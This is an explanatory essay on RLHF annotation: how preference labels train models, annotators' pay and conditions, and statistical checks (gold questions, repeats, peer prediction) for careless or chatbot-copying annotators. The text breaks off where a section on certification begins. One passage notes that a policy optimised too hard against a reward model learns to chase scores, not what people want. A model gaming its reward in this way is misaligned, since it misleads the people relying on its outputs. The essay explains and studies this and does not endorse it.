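# Verifying the Working Conditions and Quality of Human Feedback Used to Align AI Models

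## How human feedback is produced and what there is to verify

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce answers that people judge to be better. It became widely known through ChatGPT and is still a standard part of building chatbots. Much of the judging is paid work. The company that trains the model (the lab) usually buys this work from an outside supplier (the vendor), which recruits the annotators. Annotators compare, score, correct or write model answers, or write the criteria for scoring them.

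Labs and vendors may say that annotators earn at least the local minimum wage, come from a certain population, or give reliable judgments. Whether anyone, including the lab, can verify such claims depends on what evidence the annotation work leaves behind. This section starts by following a single judgment into a model.

### From one choice to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision in September 2026, gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot they are panicking about a presentation they have to give the next day. The model produces two answers. One briskly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges that this sounds stressful, then suggests one quick run-through and a couple of points to get across.

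An annotator reads both answers and picks one. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, used an eight-point scale in its early work, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow a tie. Training commonly uses only which answer won, so the strength of the preference is mostly discarded. The record of which answer won, attached to the prompt and the two answers, is a preference label.

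A lab gathers many such labels, over many prompts and annotators, and trains a second model on them. This reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, a score for how good the answer is. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the scores to the annotators' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here r(A) is the score of answer A to the prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the sympathetic answer scores 2 and the brisk one scores 1, the difference is 1, and the probability that an annotator prefers the sympathetic answer is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, and equal scores give one half. The labels therefore fix only the differences between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text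 on the theory of deep learning, makes this point formally. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. If 73 annotators in 100 pick the sympathetic answer, the difference settles close to 1.

Suppose that a fifth of those annotators are too rushed to read, so they click at random. The sympathetic answer is then chosen about 68 times in 100, and the fitted gap shrinks to just under 0.8. A hundred careful annotators with a slightly weaker preference for sympathy would have produced the same count and the same gap. The formula does not include who chose, how long they took or what they earned. A careful lab will store this information with the label, but training works the same without it.

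In the last stage, the lab trains the model it means to release, which the technical literature calls the policy. The policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The lab also penalises the policy for drifting away from its starting version. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives the usual form of this penalty, which is based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart the two versions' outputs are. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimised too hard against it learns to get high scores rather than to give people what they want. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, drops the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly from the pairs, using the same formula. With either method,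 a few minutes of one annotator's work help shape answers to prompts that no annotator saw.

### What people still judge in late 2026

People no longer supply all of the feedback. Another AI model can produce the preference label by judging the two answers against a written principle and selecting one. Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the earliest documented use of this method at scale. For mathematics, code and other tasks with a checkable result, a program can mark the answers. Reinforcement learning, much of it on such tasks, uses a growing share of the computing power that goes into leading models. By Lambert's figures for 2026, a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a judgment from a leading model costs less than a cent.

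A rubric, which falls between the free-form comparison and the automatic check, is a list of scoring criteria for one particular prompt. Lambert prints one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some criteria are hard rules (exactly five objects, each from a different culture and period), while others are matters of degree, such as whether the language stirs curiosity. A model then grades answers against the list, and the grades serve as rewards. Labs pay specialists to write criteria, but in the published recipes that Lambert reproduces, a language model drafts them.

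These developments have changed which parts of the work people do, but people still do some of it. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but have biases that pass systematically into the model. He reports that companies still see human data as a major advantage over their competitors, but concedes that nobody has properly studied the best balance of human and AI labels for different kinds of task. Some research suggests sending the hard cases to people and the rest to a model. Labs also buy prompts from people, along with worked solutions to problems at the limit of what models can do.

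*AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, November 2026) describes a year in which platforms such as Mercor recruited professionals at $100 an hour or more to review AI-written work, evaluate answers and demonstrate how they approach a problem. Their judgments are presumably harder to check than simple labels, because almost anyone can tell whether a picture of a dog has been mislabelled, but it takes a second civil rights lawyer to tell whether the first one graded a legal memo well.

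### From the lab to the annotator

Lambert describes the purchase of feedback data from the buyer's side. A smallish contract costs about $500,000 and lasts perhaps six weeks, with data arriving in weekly batches. The lab and the vendor first agree on instructions, often in an intricate document full of corner cases. The early batches are largely for calibration, and the lab expects to discard more of them than of later ones. Problems arise fairly often. Vendors have failed to deliver what they had agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action, and labs have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that were never used in a final model. Labs therefore have strong commercial reasons to monitor data quality. Lambert does not mention annotators' wages in his account of these negotiations.

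The identities of the vendors are partly secret. The best public list comes from the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations (SOMO), a Dutch nonprofit. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva compiled it from press reports, trade union statements and company publications. She found at least 30 companies supplying human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, with 18 apparently working for Amazon and 15 each for Google and Microsoft. She says the list is probably incomplete, which is reasonable because in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta declined to disclose which annotation services they had used for their models. The list also doesn't cover OpenAI or Anthropic as buyers, and "data work" includes labelling street scenes for self-driving cars as well as comparing chatbot answers, so a listed vendor may not have sold preference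 labels to anyone.

Vendors come in two main kinds. Business process outsourcing (BPO) firms typically run staffed offices with supervisors and short-term contracts. Platforms offer tasks online to freelancers, who earn by the task or project. The line between them is blurry, and published accounts classify some companies differently. Silva counts Appen, one of the largest vendors, among the outsourcing firms, while GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Indian research group Aapti Institute wrote for the German government's development agency, lists it with platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The classification matters because an office employee has a payroll record and a legal employer, while a freelancer may have neither.

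Vendors may hire annotators through other firms. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that works on Google projects, employs some annotators directly and others through at least seven staffing firms, according to union records used in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (AWU-CWA and TechEquity). Colleagues on the same projects can therefore have different rights to holidays and sick pay. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators' contracts may call them "customer service representatives", according to the moderators' union that the researchers worked with. Such an office could truthfully tell an inspector that it employs no one under the title of annotator.

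Each party along this chain holds a different part of the evidence. The lab has the labels, the instructions and the price it paid, but it often chooses to know less about the workers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers publish, records how Anthropic's statements about these workers changed. For its 2022 research, the company reported recruiting US workers on Mechanical Turk and later on Upwork, and gave their age, education, sex and ethnicity. For Claude 3, it instead said that several data work platforms were responsible for engaging and managing the workers, and it made a similar statement for Claude 4.

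The vendor knows what it pays, whom it has signed up, and how fast and accurately each person works. It shares little of this with its clients or its workers. In *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, Dias (2026) followed platform job listings for a year and found that they very commonly do not name the final client and give the project a nickname. Annotators often sign a non-disclosure agreement when they accept a task. Participants in GIZ's African consultation also complained that workers do not learn what the data is for.

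That leaves the annotator, who knows things that appear in nobody's database: the unpaid hours, whether the instructions made sense, and whether the judgment was really a human one. Dias gives a case of the last. Brazilians checking posts for Meta through Appen had to get through 40 an hour, about 90 seconds each, at roughly ten cents a post. Often, under that pressure, they asked ChatGPT. Meta was paying for human judgment and receiving, in some unknown proportion, a chatbot's. (The work was content moderation and fact-checking, but nothing about pasting a task into a chatbot is peculiar to moderation.)

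A vendor also has commercial reasons to keep bad news to itself. Silva found that a single client sometimes accounts for between 14 and 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue, while the large buyers spread their orders over many vendors. Google supplied about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue when it announced in 2024 that it was ending the contract, a year after US annotators on the project had won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google gave efficiency as its reason, and the timing does not prove that the pay rise was the cause. Appen then cut at least 100 direct employees, and nobody has counted how many freelancers lost work. Other vendors could conclude that higher wages put their contracts at risk.

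### What is known about pay and conditions

The most detailed figures for the United States come from two interested parties, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which is part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them, and the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced the results that September. Median pay was $15 an hour among the 137 people who gave a usable figure. With a median of 29 paid hours a week, that comes to $22,620 a year.

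The hourly rate overstates what many respondents earn for their time. Two thirds of respondents spend at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks to appear, and only 30 per cent are paid for this time. More than half are paid nothing for the tests that qualify them for a project. Only 22 respondents had ever worked out their pay with waiting time included, and 16 of them (73 per cent) believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point.

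Other answers concern the quality of the work as well as the pay. Only 14 per cent of respondents found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. Sixty-nine per cent work to an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One Telus worker described being paid for five minutes to review a video that might last three hours. A former worker on the platform Outlier had two hours to make a model fail, and was paid nothing if it didn't.

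The percentages from TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* describe the 160 people who answered and should not be read as estimates for the US workforce. The organisers piloted the survey with union members, then spread it through social media and worker networks. Respondents read on the opening page that the results would support "the efforts of worker organizations working to build worker power". People with a grievance had more reason than others to spend ten minutes on it. The published report also contains arithmetical errors. For example, it puts the share who worry about meeting their bills at 86 per cent, but its breakdown of 63 per cent who worry often and 26 per cent who worry sometimes adds up to 89. These problems don't make the figure of $15 an hour implausible, and one Telus worker separately put his employer's range at $12 to $14.

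The figures also pool workers with different jobs. The sample includes people who compare and score model answers, people who rank search results side by side (a task similar to preference labelling), technical writers, and evaluators of harmful content.

The evidence on poorer countries is thinner than the volume of writing suggests. The GIZ study draws on 38 expert interviews, three regional consultations and earlier literature, but it did not survey workers. Its much-repeated pay figures, $2 an hour in some cases and $1.50 in others, come from works it cites. It also contrasts US contractors earning about $15 an hour on ChatGPT with Kenyans earning under $2 for "similar work". Pidoux and colleagues describe the Kenyan job more exactly, as reviewing and classifying disturbing content. That work helped train ChatGPT's systems, but it did not involve comparing two answers, so the wage is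 weak evidence of what workers earned for preference labels in 2023, let alone what they earn now.

Pidoux and colleagues did put questions to workers, with the African Content Moderators Union distributing the link. Of the 58 people who answered on salary, 42 earned $500 a month or less, against a Kenyan average of about $590. Fifteen of 63 had contracts shorter than three months and seven had no contract at all. Of 62 who reported their actual hours, 38 worked more than eight a day. The researchers call the study exploratory, and it is. Most respondents were in Kenya, most had worked for one company, Sama, and 83 per cent were unemployed when they answered. Of the 81, 78 were content moderators, 18 of whom also did some labelling. Three people did labelling alone. (The paper's table of company sizes is best ignored, since it credits one outsourcing firm with more than three million employees.)

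The evidence of psychological harm also comes mainly from content moderators. GIZ catalogues post-traumatic stress, insomnia and depression, mostly among people who spent their shifts looking at killings and child abuse. Some annotators do see such material, for instance when they test whether a model will produce it. In the US survey, 70 per cent said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 62 per cent said it offered no mental health support. It would still be a mistake to apply the moderators' rates of illness to someone who compares two summaries of a news article.

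At the other end of the market, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg investigation, lists advertised rates of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Experts now make up 30 per cent of participants on Prolific, a British platform. The top rate is more than 250 times the $1.50 at the low end, but the two figures are not quite comparable, because $1.50 is what workers reportedly received and $400 is what recruiters offer, before any unpaid tests, waiting or rejected tasks. Only Mercor and its competitors could say how many lawyers have worked at $400 an hour, and for how many hours.

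Conditions may be improving in places. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on companies' own practices, cites several industry teams that have tried new pay structures, mental health resources and better communication between engineers and annotators. Appen told SOMO that new rates ensure that all its contributors earn at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage, and Scale AI said it has safeguards to the same effect. These statements could well be true, but outsiders have no way to check them, and it is not obvious that the vendors' customers do either.

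### Four claims and four views

Discussions of "ethical data" or "high-quality human feedback" tend to treat several separate issues as one. A lab might want to prove any of four claims about its annotation, and each needs its own evidence.

- **Fair conditions.** The annotators received decent pay for all the time they worked, under contracts, workloads and protections that meet some stated standard. The evidence is payroll, hours and the annotators' own testimony, including from those who have left.
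- **Sound incentives.** The rules of the job rewarded careful and honest judgment. Here one would want the time limits, the rejection and suspension rules, and the formula that turns tasks into money.
- **A rater pool as described.** The people whose judgments entered the dataset had the countries, languages, skills and backgrounds that the lab says they had, and did the work themselves.
- **Good labels.** The judgments are accurate where there is a right answer, and where there is none they faithfully record what the annotator thought or what the instructions asked for.

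One of these claims can be true while another is false. A lawyer paid $400 an hour may still work under a time limit too short to read to the end. A verified, perfectly representative pool of workers can be exhausted and underpaid, and conscientious people often produce good labels for low pay. In practice, poor conditions may reliably spoil the labels, in which case checking one would amount to checking the other. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer affects whether conditions and label quality need separate checks.

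There are four broad views on how to verify feedback and working conditions. Some hold that the labels are the product and that checking them is enough, for example with gold questions, which are tasks with known answers mixed in unannounced. Others want independent assessors, such as the academic project Fairwork, to inspect vendors and certify those that meet a standard. Many labour organisers argue that only annotators see enough of the work to monitor it, and that annotators' own organisations should do so under contracts that bind the labs. Some want legal requirements because they believe labs and vendors will not reveal who did the work, and on what terms, until somebody can compel them.

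## The view that checking the labels is enough

A lab mainly needs good labels from a vendor, and it can test those directly. It receives the labels in batches on its own computers and can plant test items in any batch, from any vendor in any country, without visiting the vendor's office or relying on the vendor's description of it. Annotators who can't tell test items from ordinary ones can't give them special care, whereas a manager can tidy up an office before an inspector comes.

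Supporters of this view also argue that a lab doesn't need to know whether bad working conditions make bad models. If exhaustion and low pay spoil labels, tests will pick up the damage, and the lab will have a commercial reason to act because it is paying for labels it can't use. If badly treated annotators label as well as anyone else, the model learns the same thing. Their treatment may still be a scandal, but labour inspectors are better placed than engineers to deal with it.

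The argument depends on the tests catching bad labels, and that is harder for preferences than for most annotation work.

### Labels without an answer key

People can legitimately prefer different answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical text, notes that one user may like detail that another finds verbose, and that a cautious answer suited to a safety-critical question may annoy someone making casual conversation. If 73 people in 100 prefer the sympathetic reply over the brisk one for the user panicking about a presentation, the other 27 are not mistaken. An annotator who picks the brisk reply may share that minority preference, or may not have read either reply.

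Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, turn this into a simple model of the annotator. On each comparison the annotator is either careful or careless. A careful label follows the true preference probability p, meaning the share of the population that would prefer answer A, as if the annotator were one person drawn at random from that population. A careless label is a coin flip. If the annotator is careful on a fraction η of the items, then

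P(label favours A) = ηp + (1 − η)/2

If p is 0.73, a fully careful annotator picks the sympathetic reply 73 per cent of the time. An annotator who is careful on 70 per cent of items and guesses at random on the rest picks it 66 per cent of the time, and one who always guesses picks it 50 per cent of the time. The lab wants to know η, the share of items an annotator labels carefully, but sees only the labels. The closer p is to one half, the harder it is to tell careful labels from careless ones.

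Real annotators can behave worse than those in the model. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to a contractor for several AI companies who admitted to sometimes choosing at random and sometimes deliberately picking the worst answer. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other people. But deliberately picking the worst answer does more harm than choosing at random. If ten annotators in 100 always choose against their own judgment, the sympathetic reply wins about 68 comparisons in 100, the same as if twenty annotators chose at random.

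The lab has to check each annotator while the work is going on, because waiting to see how the finished model behaves won't solve the problem. The lab pools each annotator's labels with those of many others, often adds AI-generated data, and then measures the model on dozens of tests. Liu and colleagues conclude that tracing a weak result back to one person is close to impossible.

### Checking against an expert

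The obvious check is a supervisor. An expert relabels a random sample of an annotator's comparisons, and the lab counts how often the two agree. If the expert favours answer A with probability q, the chance of agreement on one comparison is

½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½)

When p and q are both 0.73, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert only about 61 per cent of the time. Someone who is careful on 70 per cent of such items agrees about 57 per cent of the time. The lab would need roughly 1,500 relabelled items to tell the two apart reliably.

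That figure is for a simple count of agreements. Liu and colleagues also calculated a limit that no test can beat, even one with access to the true preference probabilities, which they estimated for four public datasets. In three of the datasets, most comparisons are close calls, and the ideal test still needs 100 to 500 items per annotator to reach a reasonable error rate. The fourth, Skywork, consists mostly of clear-cut pairs and needs far fewer. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check could require the expert to redo up to half of them. A lab that could afford so many experts could have them do the labelling, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

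### Checking against the annotator's own answers

Liu and colleagues propose showing each annotator some comparisons twice and counting how often the two labels match. They call this self-consistency monitoring. A coin-flipper matches half the time. A careful annotator matches nearly always, apart from a small rate of honest changes of mind, which they write as δ/2. The chance of a match is then

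½ + η(1 − δ)/2

Repeats compare the annotator's choice with their own earlier choice, so the formula no longer includes the population's preference p, and the lab doesn't have to hire an expert. It makes no difference whether 51 or 95 per cent of people share the annotator's taste. The researchers calculate that, on ambiguous data, repeats work better than even the ideal expert test over a wide range of sample sizes. However, this calculation uses assumed values of δ, and how well the method works depends on how accurate those values are.

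Careful people may change their minds more often than the method allows. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of human preference scores, and found that the typical annotator treats similar prompts inconsistently. People are presumably more consistent on exact repeats than on similar prompts, so the finding doesn't provide a value for δ. But it suggests that a strict consistency test would penalise many ordinary annotators, and removing them could change the make-up of the rater pool.

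Consistency is also easy to achieve without reading carefully. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice whenever a pair is repeated. The contractor who picked the worst answer would also be very consistent if they did so deliberately each time, as would someone who pasted every pair into a chatbot that usually chose the same answer.

### Gold questions

A lab can catch a saboteur with a gold question because the lab already knows the answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a good gold question. The answer must be close to certain, and the item must look like the rest of the work. The paper reproduces two sensible summaries of the history of the bed as an example of a pair with no clear winner. Such a pair can't show whether an annotator was paying attention. An item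 with the added instruction "please select the first option", which is common in online surveys, has a certain answer but is easy to spot while skimming.

To find suitable items, the researchers score the unlabelled pairs with an existing reward model and keep the ones it is most confident about. They suggest that human experts then review these pairs. In most of the six public datasets they tested, the model's preferences matched the recorded ones more than 90 per cent of the time on the tenth of pairs it was most confident about.

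How many gold questions does a lab need? Suppose careful annotators get 90 per cent of them right, because even careful people slip, and careless labels are right half the time. Someone who is careful on 70 per cent of items will score

0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.78

The lab has to tell a true score of 90 per cent from one of 78. Say that it accepts a 5 per cent chance of flagging a fully careful annotator and wants an 80 per cent chance of catching the other one. The standard sample-size formula gives

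n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.78 × 0.22)) / (0.90 − 0.78)]² ≈ 49

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5 and 80 per cent. About 50 gold questions are enough, which fits the researchers' own advice of a few tens or up to a hundred. In practice the lab might flag anyone who gets 41 or fewer right out of 50.

The same calculation works for the other checks. This table shows how many items each check needs to tell apart the same two annotators with the same error rates.

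| Check | Fully careful annotator | Careful on 70% of items | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert relabels pairs that split people 73 to 27 | 61% agreement | 57% agreement | about 1,500 |
| Gold questions | 90% correct | 78% correct | about 50 |
| Repeats, if careful people change their minds 1 time in 20 | 95% match | 82% match | about 26 |
| Repeats, if careful people change their minds 1 time in 4 | 75% match | 68% match | about 220 |

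Fifty gold questions are too few to reliably detect occasional carelessness. An annotator who is careful on 90 per cent of items scores 86 per cent on average, and the lab would need nearly 400 gold questions to distinguish that from 90. Some careful annotators will also be flagged by chance. Suppose that in a pool of 1,000 annotators, 100 are careful on only 70 per cent of items and the rest are fully careful. The cut-off of 41 flags about 80 of the 100 and about 52 of the 900, so roughly two in five of the people flagged have done nothing wrong. A lab that responds by checking their work more closely loses little, but a vendor that suspends everyone flagged takes income from careful annotators who scored badly by chance over a fortnight.

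Liu and colleagues tested gold questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person compared nine pairs of answers to requests such as how to smuggle weapons past customs, and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine comparisons were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like the others. For the other 45, they included an explicit instruction about which answer to select. Among people given the disguised questions, those who passed got 92.2 per cent of the remaining items right, compared with 81.1 per cent for those who failed. Among people given the explicit instructions, the figures were 90.3 and 83.3 per cent.

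Both kinds of gold question therefore separated better work from worse. The disguised kind seems to have done so more sharply, but a gap of 11 points against one of 7 is weak evidence with 45 people in each group and seven scored items per person. The experiment also had no group without a bonus, so it can't show that gold questions made anyone more careful. The scored items themselves had fairly clear answers, whereas a lab pays people largely for the close calls that a reward model can't already settle. Gold questions can't establish whether someone who takes care over easy pairs also takes care over hard ones.

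### Paying for care

Once a lab can estimate how careful an annotator is, it can tie pay to that estimate. Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for effort it can't observe. In the version by Liu and colleagues, the annotator chooses η, the fraction of items to treat carefully. Raising η takes effort, and each equal increase takes at least as much effort as the one before. The annotator also dislikes risk, and so prefers a guaranteed $50 to an even chance of $100. The lab gains from better labels and wants to pay as little as possible for them.

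If the lab could see η, it would ask for the level that suited it best and pay just enough for the annotator to accept. The researchers compare real contracts with this ideal. In reality, the lab can base pay only on n checked items, so the annotator's earnings depend partly on luck, and a risk-averse annotator wants compensation for that. The shortfall is what the lab loses compared with the ideal.

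A binary contract pays a fixed bonus to anyone who reaches a cut-off, while a linear contract pays in proportion to the score. As the number of checked items, n, grows, the shortfall shrinks as 1/√(n log n) under the binary contract and as 1/n under the linear one. Going from 50 items to 200 cuts the shortfall to about 43 per cent of its size under the binary contract and to a quarter under the linear one. The researchers prove that no contract can improve on the 1/n rate. The proof leaves out constants, so it doesn't show that linear pay is better at any particular number of checks.

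The binary bonus improves slowly as checks are added because annotators respond to it. With many checks, a careful person passes almost every time and can ease off a little. In the gold-question paper, Liu and colleagues describe how this continues until the saved effort is no longer worth the added risk of missing the bonus. More checks make the test more precise, but annotators use up part of the improvement by working closer to the cut-off. Care is more plausibly a matter of degree, but if people could choose only between a few fixed levels of effort, they couldn't ease off gradually, and earlier theory shows that a simple bonus would then do extremely well.

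A vendor should avoid making the whole bonus depend on one threshold. If it pays $100 for 42 or more correct answers on the 50 gold questions in the earlier example, a fully careful annotator has about a 6 per cent chance of getting no bonus. The vendor could instead pay $5 for each correct answer beyond the 25 that guessing would produce. The careful annotator would then expect $100, someone careful on 70 per cent of items would expect $70, a guesser would get a few dollars by luck, and each mistake would cost $5. The right rate depends on how much effort careful work takes, which no vendor knows exactly. The bonus would also have to be paid on top of base pay for all the hours worked, or it would shift more of the risk onto the annotator.

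In the theory, a single checked item with high enough stakes would be sufficient if annotators didn't mind risk at all. People earning $15 an hour for irregular work probably mind risk a good deal. The comparison between the two contracts is also theoretical so far, since the Prolific experiment used only an all-or-nothing bonus.

A more serious problem is that the model treats care as the annotator's choice. Liu and colleagues mention exhaustion and lack of expertise as causes of poor labels, but their equations treat an exhausted annotator as someone who has decided to save effort. Someone paid for five minutes to review a three-hour video, like the Telus worker in the union survey, can't watch it all even for a better bonus, and performance pay would only reduce what that person earns.

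### When a chatbot does the work

Some annotators pass their work to a language model, like the Brazilians who asked ChatGPT about posts for Meta. Their labels may be good, but they aren't the human judgment the lab is paying for.

The practice is common enough for vendors to police it. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, and two said that people had lost their jobs for it. One called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Mercor, which employed two of the three, said that its contracts forbid it and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it. An internal document told contractors who review others' work not to use AI detectors, which it described as unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously quick work. Cox doesn't give a number of dismissals. One contractor said that "tons" of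 people had been caught, but some projects have more than ten thousand contractors, according to one internal document, so this could be a small or a large share.

Academic researchers have the same problem. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from online workers, 44 had observed language model use in their data. This is a share of researchers, so it does not directly measure the share of workers who use models. The paper also cites earlier estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of workers relied on models to produce text, and that 34 per cent of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions. The true number of affected studies is probably higher than 44, since the rate was 60 per cent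 among researchers with more than five years' experience, who may have run more studies or become better at noticing model use.

Among those 44, the commonest clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 people. Only five had used automatic detectors. Twenty-five excluded the suspect answers and six kept them without any special treatment. Seventeen rejected workers' submissions, on evidence that the survey's authors consider mostly subjective. (Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.)

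Most of those clues disappear when the work is a preference label, because a click has no prose style. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) propose a statistical test of whether a model can join a group of human annotators without standing out from their usual pattern of agreement and disagreement. If a model passes such a test, counting how often annotators agree is unlikely to expose it.

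Peer prediction is a more promising approach. It needs no answer key, because it scores annotators by how well their answers track those of other annotators. The basic version rewards two people when their answers to the same question match and subtracts a penalty when their answers to different questions match. The penalty deters lazy answering. If 95 per cent of messages in a batch are harmless, an annotator who always clicks "harmless" will usually agree with the others, but will agree just as often when the vendor compares answers to two unrelated messages, so the reward and penalty cancel.

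That doesn't stop annotators who all use chatbots, because their answers move together for a reason that has nothing to do with human judgment. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, deal with this by having the buyer label the questions with a language model too, and then comparing annotators only within groups of questions to which the model gave the same label. For a simple choice between two answers, the score within each group is

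score = P(agree on the same question) − P(agree on different questions)

and the buyer averages it over the groups.

Suppose the buyer's model preferred answer A on a set of comparisons. Two careful annotators both choose A on 60 per cent of them, both choose B on 20 per cent, and disagree on the rest, so they agree 80 per cent of the time. Each chooses A 70 per cent of the time overall, so on two unrelated comparisons they would agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Their score is the difference, 0.22. An annotator who copied the model's labels would choose A every time and would agree with a careful colleague on 70 per cent of comparisons, whether or not they were looking at the same one, and so would score zero. The method measures the information that annotators have in common beyond what the model already supplied.

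Zhang and colleagues tested when this reasoning holds. The buyer's labels don't account for everything that two chatbot users have in common, as they ideally would, because separate runs of even the same model remain correlated after the adjustment. A weaker condition generally held when the buyer used the same model as the cheats: human annotators had more in common with one another than a model had with a human. That is enough to catch people who copy a chatbot, or click at random, on some or all of their items, but not someone who forms a real judgment and then blends it with the chatbot's answer in a calculated way, though few people would go to so much trouble to cheat. When the buyer doesn't know which model the cheats use, the researchers suggest trying several and keeping each annotator's lowest score.

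They then tested detection on four labelling tasks, replacing some of the real annotators with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some mostly gave the most common label. They measured the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen original annotator above a randomly chosen cheat, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On 10,461 preference comparisons, the new method scored 0.85 on average, against 0.65 to 0.70 for four alternatives, including ordinary peer prediction. In the worst tenth of trials, it scored 0.77, while the alternatives scored between 0.40 and 0.45. On the other three tasks, which involved judging hateful, offensive or toxic comments, it scored 0.85 to 0.94, but ordinary peer prediction came within about two points.

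These are good results for preference labels, but a buyer in late 2026 should not expect to reproduce them. The cheats were simulated, and the researchers had to treat all the original annotators as honest, which some may not have been. The strongest of the five models they used was GPT-4, and annotators now have far better ones. The method relies entirely on agreement between annotators that the model's answers don't account for, and this shrinks as models predict human preferences more closely. An honest annotator whose views happen to match the model's will look as if they copied it. Even at 0.85, a cheat outranks an honest annotator about 15 per cent of the time, so a low score is a poor reason to dismiss someone, though it does justify checking their work.

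### Errors and mistreatment that leave no trace

Each of these checks compares a label with another judgment, which may come from an expert, the same annotator, an answer key or other annotators, so an error they all share will pass. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists two likely examples, the tendency to find longer answers more helpful and the tendency to prefer a fluent wrong answer to a hesitant right one. If everyone leans towards the confident answer, experts will agree with the label, annotators will give it again when the question is repeated, and their labels will correlate with their peers'. If a reward model chose the gold questions, the answer key may contain the same error, because the model learned from people with the same bias. Peer prediction would reward the bias wherever the buyer's model didn't share it, because nobody could tell it from human insight using the data alone.

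Labs can look for particular errors of this kind by hiring people to check facts or by comparing answers of equal length, but somebody has to suspect the error first. This weakens the claim that tests will detect whatever damage bad working conditions do. Tests can detect carelessness, because careless annotators differ from the answer key and from each other. But if fatigue or distress pushed a whole workforce's judgments in the same direction, the labels could be consistent and still wrong.

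The checks reveal even less about how people were treated. Two annotators who each answer 45 of 50 gold questions correctly look identical, even if one worked an eight-hour day on a proper contract and the other spent an extra unpaid hour each day waiting for tasks. The other complaints that AWU-CWA and TechEquity collected may not show up in the labels either. Incentive theory doesn't let us infer good treatment from good labels. In Liu and colleagues' ideal contract, the lab pays just enough to cover the annotator's effort and match what he or she could get by turning the job down. If the alternatives are terrible, the ideal wage is very low, and the labels can still be excellent.

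Testing can also make conditions worse. Gold questions work only while annotators can't recognise them, and the OpenAI reviewers had instructions not to tell people why they were under suspicion, because an explanation would help them avoid detection. This secrecy makes sense for catching cheating, but it leaves an annotator who has wrongly lost a job with no specific accusation to answer.

Finally, although checking labels requires no access to the workplace, this helps only the lab. An outsider running the same tests would need the labels, the annotators' identifiers and the gold questions, which the lab or vendor holds, and publishing the gold questions would make them useless. A lab could let independent testers add their own questions to the work and publish the scores. That would give outsiders some evidence about label quality, but none about what the annotators earned.

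## The view that independent assessors can certify conditions

Somebody has to talk to annotators and read their contracts to learn what they earn and how their managers treat them. Supporters of certification want an independent assessor to do this and to hold every vendor to the same published standard.

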